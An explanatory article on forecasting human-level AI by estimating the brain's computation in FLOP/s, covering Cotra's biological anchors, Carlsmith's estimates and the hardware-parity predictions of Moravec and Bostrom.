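# Forecasting Human-Level AI by Comparison with the Brain's Computation

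## What is compared with the brain, and how a date follows

Some forecasters predict progress in artificial intelligence (AI) by comparing it with the human brain. They estimate how much computation a brain performs, or how much went into producing one, and predict the year when AI developers will have a comparable amount. The idea predates current AI technology. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, credits Moravec, Good and Kurzweil with the expectation that machine abilities would leap once computing power passed certain thresholds. Cotra (2020) developed the idea at length in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* while at the foundation Open Philanthropy, and later models build on hers.

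Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, points out in a summary of Cotra's report that computation has the practical advantage of being measurable in a unit. Data and algorithms, the other main ingredients of an AI system, have no standard unit.

### Counting arithmetic

Computers store most numbers that are not whole in a format like scientific notation, which pairs a string of digits with an exponent. Programmers call these floating-point numbers. One floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step on two of them: multiplying 3.1 by 0.2 is one FLOP, and adding 1.5 to the result is another. (The legal definition in the European Union's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, is slightly wider and also takes in the assignment of such a number.)

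FLOP measures an amount of arithmetic, and FLOP/s measures its speed in operations per second. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that *GATE* prices at about $30,000, runs at roughly 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s. A year has a little over 30 million seconds, so one H100 can do about 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in a year.

This literature uses FLOP and its variants inconsistently. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper on regulation, uses FLOP for the calculations in a training run and FLOPS, with a capital S, for the speed of the hardware. Others write FLOPs for the plural of the amount. *GATE* treats FLOP as an amount in its equations, but defines it in a footnote as operations "per second". The word "compute" is even less precise. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it can mean the chips, the software and infrastructure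 around them, or a measurement of how fast they calculate.

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. One H100 chip running for a year performs 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, so 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which is three orders of magnitude more, would take a thousand such chips running for a year. Forecasters count in orders of magnitude because their uncertainty is so wide. In Epoch AI's summary, Cotra's central estimates for the compute that advanced AI might require span thirteen orders of magnitude.

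### Parameters, training and running

Nearly all current AI models are neural networks, which pass numbers through layers of connected nodes. Each connection multiplies whatever passes along it by an adjustable number, its strength. These numbers are the model's parameters, also called weights. A layer that connects each of 1,000 inputs to each of 1,000 outputs has a million parameters. Cotra notes that each parameter in a simple network accounts for about one multiplication and one addition each time an input goes through, so one pass through this layer takes about two million FLOP. She estimates 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter per pass across the usual designs.

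Training sets a model's parameters. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, gives the example of a network learning to tell photographs of dogs from photographs of cats. It starts in a random state. Its developers feed in a million labelled pictures, and after each one an automatic procedure slightly adjusts the parameters to make the right answer more likely on similar pictures. The training compute is the total FLOP this takes. Running the model, or inference, means putting new inputs through the trained network, and the running compute is the FLOP/s this needs.

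A hypothetical example shows the difference in scale between running compute and training compute. Suppose a model has a billion parameters and uses 2 × 10<sup>9</sup> FLOP per pass. If it handles five inputs a second, its running compute is 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s. Suppose also that its developers trained it on ten billion examples. If we count one pass per example and ignore the extra arithmetic of adjusting the parameters, training took 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. The finished model could run continuously for about 63 years before it used as much compute as its training did. A single H100 at its rated speed could do the same training in under six hours.

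*GATE* treats training as a fixed cost that a developer pays once, after which it can copy the parameters to as many machines as it likes. Running the model costs money each time it is used.

Developers can, to some extent, trade training compute against the compute used to run a model. A model that generates long intermediate reasoning before it answers uses more compute per answer, and Bengio and colleagues report that many recent gains came from this approach. *GATE* assumes that ten to a hundred times more running compute can replace about ten times more training compute. At the upper figure, a model trained with 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP and run with a hundred times more compute would perform like one trained with 10<sup>31</sup>. Techniques for making this trade rarely span more than a few orders of magnitude in total. Any claim about how much training compute an ability needs therefore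 rests on an assumption about how much compute the developer will use to run the model.

### Two comparisons with the brain

A forecaster can compare the brain with a machine in two ways. The simpler way is to compare speeds. Brain FLOP/s is the number of FLOP/s that would be enough, with the right software, to perform tasks as well as a human brain. Cotra's central estimate is about 10<sup>15</sup>, the speed of one H100. But a chip that fast can't do what a brain does without suitable software, and a neural network gets its software from training.

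The other comparison therefore looks at amounts, and sets the training compute of an AI model beside the computation that "trained" the brain. That phrase has no obvious meaning, and Epoch AI identifies two questions that a forecaster must answer to define it. The first is whether the training lasted for one childhood and youth or for the whole evolution of nervous systems. The second is how much computation went on at each moment of it. Cotra calls each set of answers a biological anchor, a quantity from biology that serves as the starting point for estimating what AI would need. Some of her anchors combine the two comparisons. They use the brain's speed as a guide to how much running compute a model should have, and then use the known behaviour of neural networks to work out how much compute it would take to train a model of that size.

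### What the forecasts try to date

The forecast event has several names. "Human-level AI" is the loosest, meaning a system that does mental work about as well as a person, with no agreed list of which work counts. "Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) often means much the same thing. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) defines AGI more precisely as AI that could readily perform approximately all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. A cognitive task is any part of a job that a person could in principle do remotely or that the brain does, so a plumber's work includes some. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to change their workflows as needed, and could do so within a year if they prioritised it. Either one general system or many narrow ones working together could meet this definition.

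Davidson distinguishes this from AI that could *automate* all those tasks. Automation also requires enough chips to run a copy for every person whose work the AI would take over. Training compute determines whether AI can do the tasks, but the amount of work it can do depends on the compute available to run it.

Transformative AI is a different sort of target because it is defined by its consequences. Holden Karnofsky defined it in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) collects rival definitions, including one that requires AI to replace humans in at least half of economically useful work. Cotra narrows the target to a "transformative model", a single trained model that would have at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution if many copies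 of it were run. Karnofsky instead narrows it to what he calls PASTA, AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology.

An AI system could meet one of these targets without meeting another. AI that automated research and little else might transform the economy while failing at things that most people find easy. A system as able as any professional would change little if each copy cost far more to run than the professional's salary. The difference between the targets has mattered less in the forecasts' calculations. Davidson uses Cotra's framework to forecast AGI, although Cotra's stated target is transformative AI. Epoch AI's summary suggests that Cotra would have chosen the same anchors under a somewhat different definition.

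The calculation itself dates something narrower than any of these. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which compares Cotra's inputs with those of participants in a forecasting tournament, describes her model as giving the probability that the compute for building transformative AI would be attainable in a given year. The model does not cover whether anyone would then build it or how soon the world would change.

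### From a quantity of compute to a date

Let *R* be the training compute that the target would require with the algorithms of a reference year, which is 2020 for Cotra. Davidson describes *R* as the amount of compute with which experts in 2020 could have trained AGI, if they had also had two to five years to experiment with it and design a training run.

Let *C*(*t*) be the physical training compute of the largest training run at time *t*. It is the money a developer spends on that run multiplied by the FLOP that a dollar buys. Let *A*(*t*) be the efficiency gained from better algorithms since the reference year. It starts at 1, and reaches 10 when developers can get the old result with a tenth of the arithmetic. The forecast date is the first *t* at which

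*C*(*t*) × *A*(*t*) ≥ *R*.

The product on the left is the effective compute of the largest run. One could instead leave *C* alone and divide *R* by *A*, so that the requirement falls over time until the hardware can meet it. Davidson treats the two descriptions as equivalent.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *R* is 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP and the largest run in the reference year uses 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a gap of six orders of magnitude. Suppose also that physical compute grows tenfold every two years, or half an order of magnitude a year, and that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold every four years, or a quarter of an order a year. Effective compute is the product of the two, so it grows by three quarters of an order of magnitude a year. Closing the gap takes 6 / 0.75 = 8 years, which puts the date eight years after the reference year.

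| Years after the reference year | *C* (FLOP) | *A* | *C* × *A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>25</sup> | 1 | 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 4 | 10<sup>27</sup> | 10 | 10<sup>28</sup> |
| 8 | 10<sup>29</sup> | 100 | 10<sup>31</sup> |
| 12 | 10<sup>31</sup> | 1,000 | 10<sup>34</sup> |

Someone who left algorithms out would read down the column for *C* and arrive at twelve years. The general solution, as long as both growth rates stay constant, is

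*t* = (log<sub>10</sub> *R* − log<sub>10</sub> *C*(0)) / (*c* + *a*),

where *c* and *a* are the yearly gains of *C* and *A* in orders of magnitude. The formula also gives the price of an error. If the true *R* were a thousand times larger, the date would move from year eight to year twelve, which is not much for so big a mistake. But growth does the forgiving here. If effective compute gained only a quarter of an order a year, the same factor of a thousand would cost twelve years.

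Nobody knows *R* to within a factor of ten, so a serious forecast uses a probability distribution instead of a single number. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that *R* is at most 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, 50% that it is at most 10<sup>31</sup>, and 90% that it is at most 10<sup>37</sup>. At the example's growth rates, effective compute reaches those levels in years four, eight and sixteen, so the forecast gives human-level AI a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving by those years.

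### The premises

An argument of this form needs three premises. One is that researchers can estimate the brain's computation to within a usefully narrow range. They have to estimate the FLOP/s that would be enough for a computer to do the same job, because neurons do not perform floating-point operations.

This estimate must also be relevant to what an AI needs. Epoch AI describes the brain's role in Cotra's report as a "proof of concept" because the brain shows that general intelligence is possible. Cotra infers that the brain's compute is informative about the compute behind a transformative model. The argument needs this premise to apply *R*, a figure from biology, to engineering. The premise includes Karnofsky's explicit assumption that computing power is the bottleneck, so that transformative AI would probably follow once somebody could afford the necessary training.

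The remaining premise is that forecasters can project *C* and *A*. *C* depends on the price of hardware and the largest sum that anyone will spend on one run, so forecasters must project both of these as well as *A*. Cotra projects all three as far as 2100.

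## How much computation the human brain performs

Cotra's figure of about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s for the brain draws on a report by Joseph Carlsmith, her colleague at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) and compared four ways of making the estimate. He trained in philosophy and describes his numbers as back-of-the-envelope calculations.

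### What the number means

Carlsmith estimates how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can. He defines a task as a relation between inputs and outputs. One of his examples is reading a description of a complex software problem and, within an hour, writing code that solves it. The computer doesn't have to be conscious or work like a brain internally.

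He compares the project to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is made of steel. The builder might work out how many bricks would do the job of that much steel, and become confident that 100,000 are enough. The builder still wouldn't know the minimum, because a cleverer design might use far fewer. It also isn't obvious how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to.

People who talk about the brain's equivalent in FLOP/s can mean several different things. They may mean the FLOP/s that the tasks require, with no constraint on how the computer does them. This is closest to what Carlsmith studies, but a single working example cannot show what the minimum is. They may instead add a constraint of brain-likeness, so that the computer has to do the tasks in roughly the way the brain does. The number then depends on how close the resemblance must be, and it is hard to choose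 a degree of resemblance that isn't arbitrary. Or they may add a constraint of findability, and count only systems that some training process or engineering effort could actually produce. (Carlsmith also mentions looser analogies with engineered computers, which he thinks either reduce to one of these meanings or raise problems of their own.)

Carlsmith's estimate leaves out how hard it would be to find software that can do the brain's tasks, though this matters a good deal to a forecaster. A computer running at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s could be more than powerful enough for those tasks, even if any software that engineers know how to write would need a faster one.

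### Counting signals between neurons

Carlsmith gives most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the computation needed to model the brain's parts. The brain has about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons. A neuron receives signals mainly through branching fibres called dendrites. If the voltage across its outer membrane reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, sending an electrical spike down another fibre, the axon, to junctions with other neurons, called synapses. There the spike can release chemicals that raise or lower the receiving neuron's voltage. The typical size of this effect is the synapse's weight.

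Much more goes on inside each cell. Carlsmith reasons that a process within a cell can affect how the brain performs a task only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that reproduces those signals accurately can therefore leave out the rest of what happens inside the cell.

Most estimates give each neuron between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses, for a total of 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup>. The average firing rate is harder to estimate. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but the brain does not have enough energy for all of them to do so. Lennie (2003), whose calculation Carlsmith relies on, used the brain's energy supply to estimate an average of 0.16 spikes a second in the cortex, and found that an average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. AI Impacts, a research project on AI forecasting, estimates 0.1 to 2 spikes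 a second, and Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1.

For the cost of each spike that arrives at a synapse, his low figure is one FLOP, the addition of the synapse's weight to the voltage of the receiving neuron. Sarpeshkar (2010) allowed 40 FLOP for the way the effect of a spike rises and fades over some 20 milliseconds. Carlsmith rounds up to 100 to leave room for other complications. The range is then

low: 10<sup>14</sup> synapses × 0.1 spikes a second × 1 FLOP = 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s

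high: 10<sup>15</sup> synapses × 1 spike a second × 100 FLOP = 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s.

With AI Impacts' upper firing rate the high figure would double, which makes little difference on this scale.

A model must also work out when each neuron fires. Because synapses outnumber neurons by a factor of at least a thousand, this might look like a negligible extra. But the calculation above charges for a synapse only when a spike arrives, about once a second at most, while a simulation may have to update every neuron every millisecond. The two differences roughly cancel. Carlsmith compares several standard models of a neuron:

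| Model of one neuron | FLOP per step | Length of step | FLOP/s for 10<sup>11</sup> neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial neural network | 1 | 10 ms | 10<sup>13</sup> |
| Izhikevich's spiking model | 13 | 1 ms | about 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, treating the cell as a single compartment | 120 | 0.1 ms | about 10<sup>17</sup> |

The Izhikevich model reproduces many known firing patterns with only two equations. The Hodgkin–Huxley model tracks the flow of different ions through the cell membrane. Carlsmith believes the Hodgkin–Huxley model is more detailed than the brain's tasks require, and he uses the amount of computation needed to run it as his upper figure.

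Learning also takes computation, because it changes the weights of synapses and other properties of neurons. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per arriving spike for it. In artificial networks, the usual training procedure takes about as much computation again as running the network, and many changes in the brain are slow. In one study of adult mice, only 3% to 5% of the small outgrowths on dendrites disappeared and formed over two weeks. Carlsmith adds nothing for the brain's other kinds of signalling. Some chemical messengers, for instance, spread to whole groups of cells, and a neuron may need several hundred spikes to release one packet of them. Such signals can strongly affect behaviour without adding much computation. Since no item exceeds 10<sup>17</sup>, the total stays at roughly 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s.

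Carlsmith lists nine earlier writers, from Merkle in 1989 to Tegmark in 2017, who multiplied the number of synapses by firing rates in much the same way and got between 10<sup>12</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because an error in their shared approach would make all their estimates wrong.

The estimate depends especially heavily on whether a simulation updates synapses only when a spike arrives. Some simulations update every synapse at every time step. At one FLOP per synapse per millisecond, this takes 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s, so the lowest estimate from this method is at the top of Carlsmith's range. He considers updating idle synapses an inefficiency of present computers, not something the brain's tasks require.

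The range could also be much too high. Carlsmith tries the same method on a V100, an Nvidia chip with about 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> transistors and a clock that ticks about 10<sup>9</sup> times a second. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might budget one FLOP per transistor per tick and arrive at 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s. The chip actually performs about 10<sup>14</sup>, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high. Likewise, it might be unnecessary to model the brain at the level of neurons and synapses. Wärnberg and Kumar (2017) suggest that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons varies along only about ten dimensions, and a computer might be able to track those instead of every cell. On balance, Carlsmith finds the reasons for a lower figure more persuasive than those for a higher one.

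### The complexity of a single neuron

The mechanistic range would be far too low if a neuron did much more than add up its inputs and compare the total with a threshold. Biologists have known for some time that dendrites can produce spikes of their own, and that signals arriving close together on a branch can have an effect quite different from their sum. Eric Jonas, a neuroscientist Carlsmith interviewed, thought that dendrites could conceivably add one to five orders of magnitude to the computation a simple neuron model requires.

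The most specific evidence for a high figure comes from a 2020 preprint by Beniaguev and colleagues, which Carlsmith examines. They gave random synaptic inputs to a detailed computer model of a pyramidal neuron from layer 5 of the cortex, and trained artificial neural networks to predict its voltage and its spikes to the millisecond. Simple networks fitted badly. A network with seven layers, each 128 channels wide, accounted for 94.6% of the variation in voltage and predicted the spikes very accurately. When they removed the effect of NMDA receptors from the cell model, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough. This suggests that NMDA receptors make the neuron's behavior hard to predict.

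Carlsmith counts about ten million multiplications, each followed by an addition, for every millisecond of activity the seven-layer network simulates. That comes to 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s for one neuron. If all 10<sup>11</sup> neurons needed as much, the brain would need 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s, which is two million times Cotra's central figure.

But this is how much computation one way of imitating a neuron takes, and other ways may take less. Beniaguev and colleagues regard the size of their network as an upper bound and released their data so that others could look for smaller networks. They also imitated a computer model of a cell, with random inputs, and nobody knows how closely the model or the inputs resemble those of a neuron in a living brain. They tried to predict every spike to the millisecond, but the brain's tasks may not depend on such precision. In one large simulation,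 changing a single spike out of millions altered the firing of the whole network within half a second, whereas real brains keep working despite constant noise.

Predicting a system can also take much more computation than the system can usefully perform. Weather forecasters need a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, but the hurricane can't be used to run programs. To avoid this problem, Beniaguev and colleagues proposed trying to teach a living cortical neuron a task that the seven-layer network can perform, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be very strong evidence that neurons compute far more than simple models allow. Paul Christiano, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, told Carlsmith that he very much doubted a single neuron could learn such a task.

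Dario Amodei, another adviser to the project, argued that the shape of dendrites limits what they can add. Consider a simple neuron model with 1,000 inputs. Adding them up takes 1,000 FLOP, and 10 more is a generous allowance for the threshold operation, which makes 1,010. Now divide the inputs among ten dendritic branches, and let each branch apply its own threshold operation before passing its result to the cell body. The cost is

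10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120 FLOP.

The second model can compute more interesting things with 11% more arithmetic. Because the branches form a tree, there can't be more branches than inputs, so the arithmetic grows by a factor of about eleven at most.

The argument has a gap, as Carlsmith recognises, because it compares computation per time step, while his estimate counts arriving spikes. With 1,000 inputs firing once a second, an average of one spike arrives each millisecond and requires one FLOP. If a hundred branches each need a 10-FLOP operation every millisecond, the neuron requires about 1,000 FLOP in that time. That is 10<sup>6</sup> FLOP/s per neuron, or 10<sup>17</sup> for the brain, which the Hodgkin–Huxley figure already allows for. A thousand branches per neuron would raise the total to 10<sup>18</sup>. Dendrites of this kind could therefore push the estimate to the top of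 Carlsmith's range or somewhat past it, but not near 10<sup>21</sup>.

A more general reply is that much of the biological detail may not matter to the task. In crabs and related animals, around 30 neurons produce the rhythms that control the stomach muscles, and simulations with very different synapse strengths and cell properties produce nearly the same rhythm. A neuron that helps locusts avoid collisions seems to use the physics of its dendrites and cell body to take logarithms, add and multiply. A computer could do those operations directly, without simulating the dendrites. Artificial neural networks also perform complex tasks with units far simpler than biological neurons.

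These examples may be biased toward circuits that are easy to simplify. Eve Marder, an expert on the crustacean circuit, pointed out to Carlsmith that the circuit's biological machinery also lets it move smoothly between modes of operation, which most computer models cannot reproduce. The nematode worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of conditions. The obstacle seems to be a lack of knowledge rather than a lack of FLOP/s. Without such a simulation, no one has been able to check which details a model can leave out, even for a very small nervous system.

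### Simulating a brain in detail

Much higher figures come from the literature on whole brain emulation, the idea of copying a brain in software closely enough to reproduce how it works. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) estimated the FLOP/s for emulation at many levels of detail. Carlsmith cites the following:

| What the emulation represents | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Activity of populations of neurons | 10<sup>15</sup> |
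| Network of spiking neurons | 10<sup>18</sup> |
| Metabolome (the chemicals involved in the cells' metabolism) | 10<sup>25</sup> |
| States of protein complexes | 10<sup>27</sup> |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10<sup>43</sup> |

The figures for the same brain span 28 orders of magnitude. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on emulation, the consensus seemed to be that the necessary level of detail lay between spiking neurons and the metabolome, or 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP/s. Carlsmith cautions that the attendees were hardly a random sample, and he regards the estimates themselves as very rough.

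Unlike a program that only has to perform the brain's tasks, an emulation must also work like the brain. Someone who copies a mechanism without understanding it must keep any detail that might matter. Henry Markram, who led large brain-simulation projects, estimated that simulating the brain's molecules in real time would take about 4 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP/s. That estimate could be right and still have no bearing on how many FLOP/s it takes to write working code or review a scientific paper.

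### Scaling up from vision

The functional method avoids the question of detail by starting from a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do. It multiplies the computation required for that job by how many times larger the whole brain is than that part. The best-known example is *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (1998), in which the roboticist Hans Moravec used the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, to predict when computers would match the brain.

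About a million nerve fibres carry the retina's output to the rest of the brain. Moravec treated each fibre as reporting an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, about ten times a second. He knew from robot vision that a program needs around 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement. To match the retina, a computer would therefore need

100 instructions × 1,000,000 detections × 10 a second = 10<sup>9</sup> instructions a second,

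or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). He took the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, to be 100,000 times as large as the retina. That gave 100 million MIPS, or 10<sup>14</sup> instructions a second. An instruction is not the same as a FLOP, since it may only move or compare numbers, but the difference is small beside the other uncertainties.

The result works out to 1,000 instructions a second per neuron. Moravec conceded that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, but he had in mind efficient programs that do the work of a thousand neurons at a time, as the robot vision programs did. His estimate therefore rests on the claim that programs can do the work of the rest of the brain as efficiently as they do the retina's.

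Both of his steps are open to question. Besides finding edges and movement, the retina anticipates where a moving object will be, adapts to different levels of light and signals when something expected fails to appear. Carlsmith also cites measurements by Sarpeshkar that put the retina's volume at 0.4 cubic centimetres, which makes the brain only about 4,000 times as large. Comparing numbers of synapses instead gives a factor of 100,000 to a million. Depending on how the brain and retina are compared, Moravec's retina figure leads to between 10<sup>12</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second for the brain.

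Newer models of the retina use far more computation than Moravec allowed. Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) and Batty and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks to predict the retina's output spikes in response to natural images. Carlsmith estimates that these networks use about 10<sup>7</sup> and 10<sup>8</sup> FLOP/s for each output cell, compared with Moravec's 1,000 instructions a second. Scaling them up to the whole brain gives 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s. As with the single cortical neuron, though, reproducing the exact spikes may take much more computation than doing the useful work. The 2019 network uses about 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s to handle black-and-white images 50 pixels across. With a similar amount of computation, an efficient image classifier can name the objects in ten colour images a second, each 224 pixels across. Carlsmith counts the retina networks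 as only weak evidence that his mechanistic range is too low.

Image classifiers also allow an estimate from the visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes. EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories about as accurately as a person, takes 10<sup>9</sup> FLOP per image. People recognise about ten images a second, so the comparable speed is 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s. Let *k* be the factor by which this must grow before the network truly equals human recognition, and let *p* be the share of the brain's capacity that does the same job. The estimate for the whole brain is then

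10<sup>10</sup> × *k* / *p*.

Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, gives *k* a middle value of 100, because people recognise many more than 1,000 categories and cope better with unfamiliar images. The visual cortex has perhaps 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, but it does much more than classify images. He supposes classification takes up 1% of its capacity, so *p* is between 0.0001 and 0.001. These values give 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s, and his more extreme values give 10<sup>13</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup>.

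Carlsmith admits that he more or less made up both *k* and *p*, so the close match with the mechanistic range proves little. The exercise is more useful for testing higher estimates, because getting one well above 10<sup>17</sup> requires assuming that a network as good as EfficientNet-B2 does only about a thousandth of the work of 1% of the primary visual cortex. He takes this as a weak sign that his range isn't far too low.

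### Limits from energy and communication

A computer gives off heat as it works, and physics sets a minimum for some of that heat. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, this is 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. The brain uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, so it can erase at most

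20 / (3 × 10<sup>−21</sup>) ≈ 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits a second.

Ordinary FLOP erase bits. If each FLOP erased only one bit, an ideal computer running on the brain's power could perform 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s. Carlsmith lowers this figure to about 10<sup>21</sup> for arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, and to about 10<sup>19</sup> if the computer multiplies the way present chips do. The second figure implies that each FLOP erases several hundred bits.

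In theory, a computer could need more FLOP/s than this limit to match the brain, because the brain need not do anything like ordinary FLOP. A machine can in principle carry out arbitrarily complicated computations while erasing very few bits, and imitating it with ordinary arithmetic could take many more operations. Several experts were still confident that matching the brain would take far fewer FLOP/s than the limit. Living cells are less efficient than ideal computers, and Laughlin and colleagues (1998) estimated that synapses and neurons use 10<sup>5</sup> to 10<sup>8</sup> times the thermodynamic minimum energy. Carlsmith thinks the true requirement is unlikely to exceed the limit, though he relies more on arguments of this sort than on Landauer's principle itself.

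The remaining method estimates the brain's computation from how fast it moves information. Computing units sit idle when they can't get data, so a well-designed system should have some balance between communication and computation. AI Impacts measured communication in traversed edges per second (TEPS), a benchmark that times a computer as it searches a large random network by following the links, or edges, between points. For the brain, it counted each spike that crosses a synapse as one traversed edge, which gave 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> to 6 × 10<sup>14</sup> TEPS. Eight leading supercomputers had about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS. If the brain has the same ratio, it performs roughly 10<sup>16</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s.

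This method is only partly independent of the mechanistic method, because the TEPS figure is also a number of synapses multiplied by a firing rate. An error in either number would affect both estimates. The methods differ in how they set the number of FLOPs per spike, which here comes from the design of supercomputers rather than a model of a synapse. Christiano also compared the brain's communication with that of a single V100 chip and judged the brain's to be similar or worse, which would suggest 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s or less. Carlsmith didn't check either calculation and gives them little weight.

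### Carlsmith's conclusion

Carlsmith concludes that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain. He sees less than a 10% chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s is needed. These are his own estimates, and he stresses that neuroscientists have reached no consensus.

At the growth rate in the previous section's invented example, raising a requirement from 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s would delay when machines meet it by less than three years, and raising it to 10<sup>21</sup> instead would add eight years.

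A computer with enough processing speed may still have too little memory, or move data between memory and processor too slowly. Moravec assigned one byte of memory to each of 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, or 100 terabytes in total. When Eugene Izhikevich simulated a network on the scale of the human brain, he needed a hundred times as much, 10,000 terabytes, for the synaptic weights. He didn't have that much memory, so his program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step. Carlsmith assumes that memory, bandwidth and other such resources are adequate, so his figure alone can't show that any particular computer could match a brain.

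He also doubts that his interviewees were representative. They were willing to discuss the subject with him, and some were recommended by earlier interviewees, which he suspects favoured people who expect low requirements. Their views also depended heavily on where they placed the burden of proof. Some started from simple models that had worked and asked for evidence that the brain needs anything more, while others started from the full complexity of the cell and asked for evidence that any of it can be left out. Several said that opinions on the question, sometimes including their own, came partly from gut feeling or from the tradition a scientist had trained in.

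## Forecasts of when computers would match the brain's speed

The oldest forecasts of this kind compare the speeds of computers and the brain and leave out training. The forecaster picks an estimate of the brain's speed in FLOP/s and a price that a buyer might pay for a machine, then extends the historical trend in computing per dollar to find when a machine at that price would reach that speed. This point is called hardware parity, and the forecaster expects human-level AI at about the same time.

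If the chosen price now buys a speed *S*, the brain's speed is *B*, and the speed that a dollar buys doubles every *D* years, parity is

*D* × log<sub>2</sub>(*B* / *S*)

years away. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, judged the personal computers of 1999 to be a million times too slow. A million is about 2<sup>20</sup>, so the wait is 20 years if *D* is one year, 30 if it is eighteen months and 40 if it is two years. Computers had improved at all three rates. The power available at a given price doubled every two years until about 1980, every eighteen months in the 1980s and every year in the 1990s. Moravec expected the gap to close in two or three decades.

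### Moravec's predictions

Moravec had been making such forecasts since the 1970s, when he was a student at Stanford trying to steer a vehicle around obstacles with a television camera. He set out the argument in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976) and, less technically, in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976). He estimated that human vision applies 10,000 simple operations, such as detecting edges, to a million-point image every second. The PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, needed 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. A separate estimate based on the number of neurons also gave a factor of about a million.

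A thousand dollars already bought a small machine almost as powerful as a PDP-10. Moravec expected prices to fall a hundredfold in the next five years and tenfold in the five after that. By the late 1980s, a million dollars would buy the equivalent of a million such machines, enough to match a human.

He later described in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) how the date slipped. At first he imagined an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme. By the end of the 1970s nobody seemed likely to fund one, and he thought a supercomputer might be fast enough in about twenty years. In the 1980s he scaled up from the retina to the whole brain by counting neurons and got 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second. His book *Mind Children* (1988) predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would reach this speed before 2010 and $1,000 personal computers by 2030. (His 2004 account gives the price of the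 personal computer in this forecast as $10,000.) In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, which raised the figure to 10<sup>14</sup>, but the price of computing had fallen faster than he had assumed, so the date hardly moved.

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) predicts that cheap machines will match the brain's computing power in the 2020s. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of that target. Moravec thought their owners would never use a $20 million machine to replicate one human when so many people were available, so AI would have to wait until hardware that matched the brain cost about $1,000.

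Moravec was less consistent about when AI itself would arrive. Replying to critics in 1998, he wrote of working towards AI "around 2020", but in *Rise of the Robots* he expected machines to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050.

### Bostrom and Kurzweil

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used Moravec's 10<sup>14</sup> as a lower bound. For an upper bound, he multiplied 10<sup>11</sup> neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal, and got about 10<sup>17</sup>. His signalling rate is at least a hundred times the average firing rate Carlsmith later used. The fastest supercomputer at the end of 1997 did 1.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations a second. Assuming a doubling time of twelve to eighteen months, Bostrom projected that supercomputers would reach the lower bound between 2004 and 2008 and the upper bound between 2015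 and 2024. He added that AI researchers might have to wait up to ten years longer for machines that fast. In a 2008 postscript, he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%.

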